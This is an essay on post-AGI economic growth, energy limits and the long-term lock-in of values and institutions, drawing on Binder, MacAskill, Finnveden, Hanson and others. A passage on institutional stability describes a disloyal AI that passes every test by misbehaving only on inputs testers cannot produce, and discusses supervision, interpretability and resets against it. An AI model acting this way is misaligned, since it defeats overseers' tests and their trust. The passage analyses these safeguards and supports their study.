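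Robots have lacked good control more than capable hands. A surgeon can use a robot to peel a quail's egg without damaging the membrane inside, but MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that general-purpose robots working by themselves were about as dextrous as "an extremely drunk person". Improving their control is largely a problem of better AI. Robots could also be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labor worth $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

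In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculated how fast such an economy could grow. He started from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, replaced human labor with robots and computers, and worked out the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If people consumed half of the output instead of reinvesting it, output would double every 20 months.

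The calculation assumes no new technology. Hanson notes in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers, and every fifteen years in the industrial age. Going from there to a yearly doubling would be a smaller speedup than either of the two earlier transitions.

It would start slowly, though, because the automated factories don't exist yet. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, robot output now doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. Suppliers of high-precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints, can support about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, which is 30 times present output but far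 short of a workforce of billions.

Binder's figures also depend on robots doing nearly everything. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. That is only a little over four doublings, so a long industrial explosion would need robots to learn the remaining tasks too. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks AI that could keep itself going without people is nearly imminent, whereas the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never arrive. They disagree partly about tacit knowledge, the skills workers have but can't easily write down.

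Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. Somebody who cross-posted it to the EA Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This seems right about the tables, which don't show whether anybody would reinvest so much. Binder's reasons for expecting an explosion are mostly about incentives. A country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than one that banned them, and if output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the output.

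### Forty-four doublings

Energy limits how far and how fast this growth can go. A power system's energy payback time is how long the system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If that time is a year, the system can't double in a week, however cheap everything else becomes.

Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, mostly because engineers build them to last for decades. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder designs a system to last only one year. Its panels are thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, and robots unroll them and staple them to the ground. Batteries made from iron ore store power for the night. With power lines 1,000 kilometers long, the system generates the energy used to make it in about ten days. When Binder includes the factories that make the system and construction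 time, it could double every 16 days, and other versions take between ten days and a month.

The design needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder warns that robots and computer chips, which need long supply chains, may take longer to reproduce than the power system. Doubling every month is therefore close to the best case for the whole economy, and doubling every year is a more cautious estimate.

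The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, some 2 × 10^13 times what humanity uses. Human energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output. It has grown about tenfold in the past century, doubling about every 30 years.

| Energy use reaches | Doublings from today | At one every 30 years | At one a year | At one a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's panels on all the Earth's land | 8 | 250 years | 8 years | 8 months |
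| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 13 | 400 years | 13 years | 13 months |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 1,300 years | 44 years | Under 4 years |

The calculation shows how little time sustained doubling would take, but the growth rate is unlikely to stay constant. Binder estimates that the first two doublings of electricity alone would take six years. Materials would start to run short soon afterward. At about 100 terawatts, between two and three doublings from now, the panels would have used up known reserves of iodine and cesium, though seawater contains plenty of iodine and other designs might avoid cesium.

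After about eight doublings there would be no land left. Fusion wouldn't solve the problem, because fusion plants that produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on the Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Most of the remaining 36 doublings would have to happen in space, where plastic film and staples would be useless. The direct flight that uses the least fuel from the Earth to Mercury, an obvious source of metal near the Sun, takes about three and a half months. To double every month in space, factories would have to make nearly everything from local materials.

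44 years is a reasonable figure for a fast but not extreme expansion, and under four years looks very unlikely. Both are far shorter than 1,300 years. An industrial explosion can also matter for research without reaching the Sun's whole output. In the earlier table, the decade's progress rises from about 105 ordinary years to 175 if equipment doubles every year instead of growing by 4 percent. More factories would also make more chips, which would allow more AI research, but none of this would shorten the thirty-year drug trial.

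### AI as normal technology

Some critics think other limits matter more than these physical ones. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They compare it to electricity and the internet, so they expect its effects to be large.

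Narayanan and Kapoor separate the *invention* of new AI methods from *innovation*, the development of products that use them. Individuals and companies then have to adopt those products, and adoption has to spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electricity is the classic example. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors.

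Faster invention can't remove the delays that come after invention. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. This argument is strong for anything that requires permission. For example, if the law requires two years of safety data, collecting it takes two years however intelligent the system is.

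Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion without stopping it. A few years' delay hardly matters compared with the uncertainty over whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread more like skilled immigrants than like cars or trains, because a company can give them work without rebuilding everything first, and generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer did. This argument is more persuasive for office work than for factories, which Binder expects to take years to build.

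A rapid approach to technological maturity would also require much less adoption of AI than a transformation of everyday life. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI a rounding error in everyday life and thinks the revolution it has begun could take a century. But AI can do research without families changing how they eat or travel. A few companies and governments would have to use it heavily, and they are already among its most eager users. Nearly half of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey used AI every day. A new weapon could likewise change the balance of power long before most hospitals had replaced their computers.

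Gradual change can still have a radical result. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests that Narayanan's comments describe smooth progress over the next few decades toward AI that could replace humans in much of their work. If so, the disagreement is largely about dates. Narayanan has become more explicit about what could upset the forecast. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan's lecture to a machine-learning conference, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through AI that improves itself. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

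The coming decades could still be decisive even if adoption took decades. Slow adoption would make it less likely that the whole process finishes within a few years of AI matching human researchers, and it would give governments much longer to respond. If the process took a century, as Lambert thinks possible, most people now alive would influence only its beginning.

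## Why change might stop when invention does

If civilization reaches technological maturity, whether in ten years or three hundred, no new invention can then upset the distribution of power or the prevailing values. The more of past upheaval that came from invention, the calmer history would become.

Before the Industrial Revolution, much social change did not come from invention. Farming economies grew so slowly that most people used much the same tools as their great-grandparents, but rulers still fell often. Ancient Egypt went through about thirty dynasties in 2,800 years. Christianity grew from a tiny sect into the official religion of the Roman Empire in about 350 years, and no invention of the period explains its rise. The basic structure of society changed much less. The last native pharaohs, like the first, ruled over priests, scribes and peasants who farmed the Nile floodplain.

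An end to invention might therefore make the future resemble ancient Egypt, where the broad shape of society persisted while its rulers kept changing. It would not be enough to preserve a particular regime or creed. Most of the extra stability would have to come from specific technologies invented on the way to maturity.

| Source of change | Does maturity itself remove it? | What else could remove it |
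|---|---|---|
| New technology | Yes | A dominant power that suppresses inventions |
| Ageing and succession | No | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI that holds office |
| Replacement of one generation by the next | No | The ability to choose successors' values |
| Rebellion | No | Loyal AI in the army and police |
| Natural disaster | No | Backups, stored energy and settlements in space |
| Error | No | Better forecasting, in part |
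| Foreign attack | No | World government, binding treaties or defense-dominance |

### What has upset societies so far

According to *AGI and Lock-in*, new technology can change values by giving an advantage to people who hold particular ones. Farming, for example, brought larger groups together and favored those who accepted hierarchy. Technology can also change which ideas spread easily, as the printing press did for Protestantism. Technological maturity would end both effects, though not immediately. Gutenberg was printing by about 1450, Luther wrote his theses in 1517, and Europe's religious wars went on until 1648. The last major invention could likewise disrupt societies for two centuries.

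Ageing will continue unless somebody invents a way to stop it. In a 2005 Econlib post, Bryan Caplan wrote that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, because it could let totalitarian rule last. He thinks succession did more than anything else to change the ideology of the Soviet Union and Communist China.

Statistics on dictators suggest a smaller effect. Sandberg modeled how a ruler's age affects the risk of losing power, and estimated that without ageing the average dictator would rule only four years longer than the current average of roughly twelve (podcast interview, *Oxford University’s Dr Anders Sandberg on if dictators could live forever*, Wiblin and Harris 2018). Relatively few dictators die of natural causes, and most lose power to the people around them.

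Even when dictators die in office, their regimes usually survive. Political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 such deaths between 1946 and 2012. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* reports that the regime remained intact through the following year in 87 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent when dictators left in other ways, such as coups and civil wars.

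These findings are less reassuring about ageless dictators than they seem. Stalin and Mao both died in office during those years, and both regimes survived. But within three years of each death, Khrushchev had denounced Stalin's terror and Deng Xiaoping had begun to undo Mao's economic system. Caplan has changes like these in mind, and they don't show up in a count of regimes that survive for a year. Sandberg's average is also a poor guide to rare cases. If one ageless dictator in fifty could hold power for a thousand years, that one would matter more than the other forty-nine, and no historical record could reveal it because every dictator so far has aged. Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist, finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Longer lives or better methods of keeping power might explain the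 rise.

Values also change as the young replace the old. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who had designed subjects to approve of the regime would have little need to watch them. Societies without a dictator could also keep their values from changing if each generation made sure that its successors agreed with it.

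Rebellions succeed when a regime's soldiers and police join in or stand aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to defeat them. Loyal AI in those jobs would prevent mutinies, and mass surveillance would make it hard for anyone else to organize. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022, one could rent computing power comparable to a human brain's, or greater, for about $10 an hour. At that price, having an AI watch one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would cost $700 trillion a year, about six times annual world output. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the cost would fall below 1 percent of world output. That would take 12 to 39 years at the rates of decline they cite, which range from 6-fold to 300-fold a decade.

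Natural disasters should also matter less. A large asteroid or volcanic eruption threatens all of humanity mainly because its dust could block the Sun for years and kill the crops. AI doesn't need food, so it could keep running through those years on nuclear power or stored energy.

Error is harder to eliminate as a source of change. MacAskill expects AI to forecast so well that leaders would rarely lose power through a mistake. That is plausible when the threat is a flood or an epidemic, but human rivals would have good forecasters too, and each side could plan around what the other expected.

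Karnofsky adds that some change comes from governments trying to improve people's lives. Near technological maturity there may be less left to improve, so a government might decide to keep things as they are.

### How an institution could keep its goals

*AGI and Lock-in* gives the most detailed technical argument that an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years. It assumes AI that can do everything humans can, at least as well and as cheaply, but it doesn't assume superintelligence.

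Written rules preserve goals badly because later readers can't ask the people who wrote them about new cases. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they would have thought about embryo research. An AI could discuss thousands of difficult cases with the founders of an institution, and their successors could consult the AI for as long as it existed. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret the US Constitution.

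Digital copying could keep that AI unchanged. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted each year, and engineers restore all the copies every year to the version most of them share. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted in the same year is about 1 in 3,400, so the original would probably survive for only a few thousand years. With eleven copies, the chance is about 1 in 2 billion, and the original would have a 99.96 percent chance of surviving a million years. These odds hold only if the copies fail independently, and storing them on different continents would protect them from an earthquake but not from a flaw they all share.

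Perfect storage doesn't prevent *value drift*, in which an AI's goals change as it learns. An AI that runs a country has to keep learning, so its goals could shift even if its software worked exactly as intended. Finnveden and colleagues propose frequent resets. For an important decision, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original AI, explain the situation to each in a different order, and have them discuss it. Systems in routine jobs would often return to a tested state. Those that needed long experience would work under supervisors that had learned less and so were less likely to have drifted.

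A disloyal AI might still pass every test if it misbehaved only when it saw something the testers couldn't produce, such as the prime factors of a huge number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising systems whenever they receive an unprecedented input, and using tools that reveal what an AI is thinking. Majority votes among copies protect less well against arguments than against accidents, because an argument that persuades one copy may well persuade them all. If some line of reasoning kept causing trouble, a sufficiently cautious institution could use simpler AI to recognize it and prevent the other systems from encountering it.

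Finnveden and colleagues think there are solid arguments that information can be preserved and that a dominant institution could fend off disasters and rebels. They are somewhat less certain that AI can be loyal and stay loyal. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but can't show that they have ruled out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve that by giving up progress altogether. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 percent.

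Robin Hanson doubts that immortality leads to stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that cities, clubs and nations can live indefinitely but often change their values a great deal. Software is immortal too, Hanson writes, but "it consistently rots". In *Will World Government Rot?*, he writes that as programmers keep adapting a program to new features and hardware, its parts become entangled and each further change becomes harder, until somebody discards the program and starts again. Hanson sees similar decay in legal systems and empires. He also cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, who found that premodern states became steadily more likely to collapse over roughly their first two centuries.

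Most of Hanson's examples are systems that had to adapt to a changing world. A mature civilization would have no new hardware to adapt to, so the decay that comes from adapting should slow down. An untouched copy of a program from 1985 still does what it did then, though it may no longer be much use. Resetting an AI to its original state would likewise preserve its goals better than its competence. It would therefore be hardest to keep an institution the same while technology was still changing quickly, because that is when it would need to learn the most.

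Values might also stabilize without such elaborate precautions. Finnveden and colleagues think this could happen by default if four conditions came together:

- Technology reaches maturity.
- Humans stop ageing.
- People can cheaply and reliably give AI any goal.
- AI is equally good at acquiring power and resources whatever its final goal.

They describe the combination as "not very unlikely". The last condition is meant to stop competition from favoring some values over others, but equal ability may not be enough. If one group reinvests everything and grows 5 percent a year, while another spends more on enjoying life and grows 4 percent, the first will be about 120 times as large as the second after 500 years. The second group could keep up only by postponing its enjoyment.

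Another way values could freeze unintentionally is if AI's values don't adapt as people's values change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) finds this risk of lock-in in a model of the social norms of a population that uses AI frequently. A model like this can show how values would freeze, but not how likely that is.

### War and competition

A government with loyal AI and a backup of everything can still lose a war. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years and the Aztec empire about a century, and foreign armies ended both. Foreigners can also undermine a government by being better off. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system when they saw how much richer and happier people were elsewhere. In a post for Econlib, he says totalitarian states can't shut out such influences without falling dangerously far behind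 their rivals. Technological maturity would make isolation safer, since a closed country can't fall behind in technology once there is nothing left to invent.

Technological maturity wouldn't eliminate armies, though. Karnofsky reports that Hanson criticized his discussion of lock-in, arguing that competition between societies would keep the world changing. Karnofsky agrees that technology is less likely to remove competition than the other sources of change, but suggests three ways competition might disappear.

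One possibility is that whoever first automates research takes over. Karnofsky thinks a lead of a few months could be equivalent to several centuries of technological progress. The estimates in earlier sections imply a much smaller advantage. If a decade of accelerated research contains 280 ordinary years of progress, a three-month lead is equivalent to about seven years, or about 16 in the aggressive scenario. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and didn't use it to conquer the world. A seven-year lead in every military technology at once would be a greater advantage, but it isn't obviously decisive.

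The major powers might instead divide up the galaxy and promise never to attack one another. Treaties like this usually fail when one side expects to gain by cheating. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build a treaty into all the AI that runs their armies and police, provided each could inspect the other's systems well enough to confirm it was there. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that countries could make irrevocable threats, such as a commitment to retaliate against weapons of mass destruction even if doing so caused themselves great harm. Enemies would have more reason to believe such a threat than a president's word, but nobody could call it off if a false alarm triggered it.

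Karnofsky's remaining possibility is *defense-dominance*, where holding territory or power is much easier than taking it. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches gave defenders the advantage for a while, until attackers found new weapons. At maturity there would be no more new weapons, so whichever side had the advantage would probably keep it. That side could be the attacker, so maturity would not necessarily bring peace.

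MacAskill thinks star systems could plausibly be easy to defend. An invading force would have to cross several light-years and then fight an enemy with a whole star's energy. But destroying a settlement may be much easier than occupying it. A one-kilogram projectile moving at 90 percent of the speed of light has as much energy as 28 million tons of TNT. If it were launched from 4.2 light-years away, the distance to the nearest star, the light from the launch would reach the defenders less than six months before the projectile did. At 99 percent of the speed of light, they would have about two weeks. Rivals might still leave each other alone for fear of retaliation, as nuclear powers have so far, but deterrence would have to work every time over a million years.

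Hanson adds that even a power that ruled all of Earth's civilization would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues expect first contact to be billions of years away. That rules out strict permanence, but an order that lasted a billion years would be more than enough for the argument.

Karnofsky describes three long-run futures, and which one comes about depends on which sources of change remain. Governments could freeze society as they chose (*full discretionary lock-in*) only if essentially all of these sources had disappeared. If military competition continued, the most productive and aggressive digital minds would come to fill most of the galaxy (*predictable competitive dynamics*). Karnofsky thinks Hanson's criticism implies a future of this kind, in which the population grows until nearly everyone has to work nearly all the time to survive. The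 future might instead stay unpredictable (*true dynamism*) because somebody deliberately enforced diversity.

Empires could go on rising and falling in the competitive future, but the winners would have much the same values whoever they were.

### How rare upheaval would have to be

None of these measures would eliminate the risk of upheaval. If the chance of upheaval is h each year, an order survives for t years with probability (1 − h)^t, which is close to e^(−ht) when h is small.

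| Yearly chance of upheaval | Survives 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 99% | 37% | Almost never |
| 1 in 100 million | Over 99.99% | 99.99% | 99% | 0.005% |

As with disruptive inventions, slower change alone is not enough for an order to last a million years. An order with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending each year would be about a hundred times as stable as an Egyptian dynasty, but it would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years and about a 1 in 10^43 chance of lasting a million. For an even chance of lasting that long, its yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million.

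Even natural disasters could end a stable order within a million years. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that the risk of a natural catastrophe destroying humanity or permanently ending civilization is about 1 in 10,000 this century, or 1 in a million per year. At that rate, an order as vulnerable as humanity is now would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving natural catastrophes for a million years. An AI civilization would have to be considerably tougher than present-day humanity to have a good chance of surviving even asteroids and volcanoes for that long.

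Nobody knows the yearly risk that the order would end, and this uncertainty makes long survival much more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a 20 percent chance that the order is so stable that the risk is practically zero. Averaged over the two cases, the chance of survival is 49 percent for 10,000 years and 20 percent for a million. Using the average risk of 1 in 12,500 a year instead would wrongly put the chance of lasting a million years close to zero. Almost all of the chance of very long survival comes from the possibility that the order is extremely stable.

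The longer the order lasted without an upheaval, the more likely it would be the stable kind. That probability would rise from 20 percent at the start to 40 percent after 10,000 years and 97 percent after 50,000. Someone who considered the table's four rates equally likely would give an order a 34 percent chance of lasting a million years.

The 20 percent in this example is the chance that the order is actually stable, while Finnveden and colleagues gave 20 percent as the chance that such an order is possible. Even if it is possible, someone still has to build it and defeat any opposition. If the chance of that were one in four, the figure would fall to 5 percent, which is still a serious probability for something that would affect most of the future.

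*AGI and Lock-in* argues that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. Karnofsky similarly notes that societies opposed to lock-in would keep getting chances to change their minds, whereas a society that favored it might need only a few years to establish it. But this doesn't show that the present century is decisive. If an upheaval happened every 10,000 years on average, and one in a hundred produced a permanent order, that order would take about a million years to appear and might not depend on anything people do today.

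### Ideas after the last invention

Christianity's rise suggests that ideas can transform a society without new machines. The end of invention wouldn't prevent another such movement, and culture might also drift for no particular reason. A comment on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, argues that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to keep up. The commenter thinks that without such pressure, societies can quickly backslide or drift at random, and that nobody knows how to prevent it. If so, ending competition would remove one source of change but make backsliding and drift more likely.

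Even slow drift adds up. If a culture takes random steps of equal size, its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. A culture that moved one step each century would typically be about 10 steps away after 10,000 years and 100 after a million. Ageless people who remembered the old ways, or AI that consulted a stored record of them, could repeatedly correct the drift. Long-lived institutions might therefore resist drift much better than human cultures have, but only if the people in charge wanted them to.

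Philosophical discovery is a harder problem because thoughtful people would welcome it. Finnveden and colleagues concede that all institutions that pursue philosophy ambitiously might eventually converge on similar behavior, for example if there are moral truths to discover. If so, their claim that many different values could last would hold only for institutions that refused to pursue some questions.

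An institution determined to keep its values could stop investigating philosophy and, if it had the power, prevent everyone else from investigating it too. Finnveden and colleagues think purely technological progress is much less likely to change values, so the institution could let that continue. They hope few institutions would refuse to think about philosophy to protect their values. An institution could also resist every change except those made in ways it had approved in advance, such as by democratic vote or moral reflection. Its values could then change completely while its procedures persisted.

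### Stopping change before maturity

While Japan was largely isolated, it almost completely suppressed the use of guns, until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and the government began to rearm. The policy worked only as long as Japan faced no well-armed outsiders, and a power that dominated the whole world would have no outsiders to face.

Such a power might be able to stop political change long before technology stopped advancing. Finnveden and colleagues argue that new technology usually overturns the balance of power only when rivals are fairly evenly matched. A coalition that already controlled most of the world's resources, and could make as many loyal AI workers as it liked, could adopt almost any invention faster than a small group of rebels. It would have to prevent others from acquiring weapons that could destroy it everywhere at once, and from escaping into space to build a rival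 civilization. It might also have to suppress a few dangerous ideas, or ban AI more capable than its own. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a centralized world might be vulnerable to a single attack that a divided world would survive.

If they are right, lasting arrangements don't depend on technology having a limit. They could begin with 10,000 years of ordinary progress still to go before technological maturity, as long as one power had loyal, roughly human-level AI and an unbreakable monopoly on force. Approaching maturity quickly would then matter mainly because it might let somebody gain that monopoly.

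A monopoly could also arise by agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that explosive growth may make a global government more likely, and that its constitution could last an extremely long time. For this reason, Caplan saw movement toward world government as the great political danger. Hanson doubts that a single power will suddenly take over, but thinks a world government is likely to arise eventually. He had long worried that one might decay or forbid people to settle other planets. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that he had overlooked the most worrying case, a competent world government with bad values.

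This makes Hanson wary of proposals to restrain competition while humanity reflects on what it wants. An authority strong enough to hold back every rival for centuries could also fix its own values in place. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under such an authority than if competition continued.

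## Whether the outcome depends on who and what comes first

If arrangements could last for millions of years after civilization reached technological maturity, it would matter enormously which ones were in place at that point. But people now could affect this only if different histories can lead to different arrangements at maturity. The completion conjecture makes that less obvious, because it implies that every civilization that keeps doing research eventually has the same important capabilities, whatever its scientists work on first. Sandberg calls the conjecture "in a sense a denial of the path dependency of technology."

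Any lasting difference must therefore lie in values, institutions or the division of resources. The order in which technologies arrive could help determine what kind of society a civilization becomes, even if every order leads to the same technologies in the end.

### Five claims about the long-run future

Of the five claims about the future of intelligent life that *AGI and Lock-in* compares, only contingent stability makes early events decisive.

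| Claim | What it implies for present choices |
|---|---|
| Extinction: humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years | Every path has the same ending |
| Evolution: competition drives life toward maximal reproduction | The winners have the same values whoever starts ahead |
| Moral convergence: reflection leads everyone to the same goal | Every thoughtful civilization ends up pursuing it |
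| Permanent unpredictability: nobody can ever foresee the next thousand years | Later events swamp whatever people do now |
| Contingent stability: many different societies could last, and early events determine which | They could matter for most of the future |

The extinction claim rules out influence over trillions of years, but it would make the decisive period unimportant only if humanity were nearly certain to end within a few centuries. If humanity had 500,000 years left, arrangements that lasted until the end would still cover about a hundred times the length of recorded history.

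The evolution claim is more serious. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson points out that values could stop changing because one power takes over and forbids change, or because competition in a stable world gradually makes the fittest values the most common. The result depends on who takes over in the first case, but not on who starts ahead in the second, provided the competition runs to the end.

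The outcome might not depend on who and what comes first, because competition may eventually favor the fastest-growing groups wherever they start. But this could take centuries. A group with 1 percent of all resources that grew one percentage point a year faster than everyone else would need about 460 years to control half of them. If the major powers agreed on a permanent division after the first century, the group would have less than 3 percent. Competition therefore defeats the argument that the coming decades are decisive only if nobody can stop it early, and the technologies that make institutions stable could also stop it.

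Finnveden and colleagues think permanent unpredictability is unlikely. *Persistent Path-Dependence* compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably at first but always settles in a single slot. The comparison shows that past upheaval doesn't guarantee future upheaval, but it isn't evidence that history will settle. That depends on whether the sources of change disappear. Moral convergence is the hardest of the rival claims to dismiss.

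### The order in which technologies arrive

Some technologies have to come before others. Telescopes require clear glass, and in 1714 Emanuel Swedenborg noted that a flying machine would need a motor powerful enough for its weight. But Sandberg thinks the order is often largely accidental, because many technologies develop slowly and independently. Some are "sleeping beauties" that go a long time before anyone invests in them, as semaphore signaling did.

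Whatever comes first attracts investment, sets the standards that later products have to meet, and gains users who are reluctant to switch. It also shapes public attitudes and the first regulations. These advantages can last for decades, but if the completion conjecture is true, they can't permanently prevent an important capability from being developed.

Sandberg's best example of a more lasting effect is a history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages. He sees no strong reason why they couldn't have, and thinks this would have prevented the massive epidemics that followed Europeans' arrival in the Americas. Both histories end up with ships and vaccines, but different peoples might now govern the Americas. The order alone would not have been enough, because somebody would still have had to bring the vaccines to the people who needed them.

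*Differential technology development* is the strategy of speeding up or slowing down technologies so that those that reduce risks arrive before those that create them. One ancient precedent is from China's Warring States era, when followers of the philosopher Mo Zi spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped besieged cities, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical. Sandberg prefers speeding up protective technologies to slowing down dangerous ones, because bans have a mixed record.

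Faster research could shorten the time between the invention of a weapon and the defense against it. In the conservative scenario, a decade contains about 280 ordinary years of progress, so a ten-year gap would shrink to about four months. An attacker would have less time to exploit the gap, but defenders would also have only four months' warning, and factories and governments might take much longer than that to put the defense in place.

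Sandberg is concerned with disasters, but the same reasoning applies to lasting arrangements. Suppose engineers learn to build loyal AI soldiers before anyone can inspect an AI to find out whom it obeys. A general could then seize power with an army whose loyalties nobody else could check. If the inspection tools came first, a legislature could refuse to accept soldiers that failed the test. A century later, both societies would have the same two technologies, but the first might still be a dictatorship.

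### What a head start is worth

The order in which rivals arrive could also matter. On the earlier estimates, a three-month lead equals only about seven years of progress at the ordinary pace. But *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that an intelligence explosion could turn even a small lead into a decisive advantage, because capability would grow faster than exponentially.

Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, with one three months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always 1.19 times as capable as the follower. If r in the growth equation is 1.5, each doubling takes 29 percent less time than the last, and the gap widens. The leader is then 1.2 times as capable as the follower after its first doubling, twice as capable after its fifth and 11 times as capable after its tenth.

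But if capability levels off at that point, the follower catches up three months later. Capability must level off eventually if technology has a limit. To keep an advantage after that, the leader would have to use its temporary lead to gain something that a rival with equal technology couldn't take away.

MacAskill estimates that launching small probes toward every star system in the galaxy, and toward other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. If star systems belonged to whoever reached them first and were easy to defend, whoever launched first could keep almost all of them.

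Three months may not be long enough, however. If factories double their output every year, a three-month lead gives the leader only 19 percent more output, however much better its software is. The leader would need some way to turn better software directly into control, such as disabling a rival's weapons or persuading its allies to change sides. A lead of months could therefore give a decisive advantage, but this is far from automatic. A lead of two or three years would be much more dangerous.

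### Lock-in escape velocity

A government could rule forever without knowing at the start how to do it. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they stay in power for 10 years. In that time they find a way to secure the next 20, and during those they secure the next 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine extended their lives faster than they aged.

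The first five terms bring the total to 10, 30, 70, 150 and 310 years, and the seventeenth brings it past 1.3 million. Whether the government lasts that long depends on how risky each term is.

| Length of terms and risk of losing power | Survives 1,270 years | 1.3 million years | 1.3 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every term lasts 10 years, with a 10% risk | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |
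| Terms double in length, each with a 10% risk | 48% | 17% | 6% |
| Terms double in length, and the risk halves each time, starting at 10% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Doubling the terms makes an enormous difference even if each is as risky as the last, but the chance of survival still falls toward zero. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives the exact condition. If h(t) is the risk per year at time t, the chance of surviving until time T is

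S(T) = exp(−∫h(t)dt), integrated from 0 to T.

The government has some chance of lasting forever only if the integral of the yearly risk stays finite, so that risk must fall faster than 1/t. If each term is twice as long as the last but carries the same total risk, the yearly risk falls only about as fast as 1/t. To reach escape velocity in the strict sense, rulers have to make each longer term safer than the shorter one before it.

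Finnveden and colleagues also think that lock-in could be gradual, and that this would make it easier to start. Rulers could spread the cost over many decades and learn to build more stable AI as they went. They wouldn't have to agree at the outset on what to preserve. A group unsure of its values could start by making society safe from war, and settle on its aims over several centuries.

Rulers might want stable institutions for purely selfish reasons. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if AI made wars and power struggles happen many times faster, people in power might need far more stable institutions just to keep their positions for a normal lifetime. Once they had built these institutions, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

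The weak point is the assumption that each period of security makes the next one easier to secure. *The vulnerability of aging states*, the 2023 study by Scheffer and colleagues that Hanson cites, provides a historical test. It covers 324 premodern states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The risk that a state would end rose for about two centuries and then leveled off. A few states lasted for millennia, but escape velocity requires the risk to fall.

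Premodern rulers had strong reasons to use their power to secure their future rule, yet their generals and heirs often brought them down. This is good evidence that power alone doesn't let a ruler stay in control indefinitely. It is much weaker evidence about rulers with loyal AI, who would not depend on generals and heirs.

### The record of failed attempts

Many rulers have tried to make their values permanent, and most have failed. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. Technology might remove the obstacles that defeated such rulers, but only if it works as expected.

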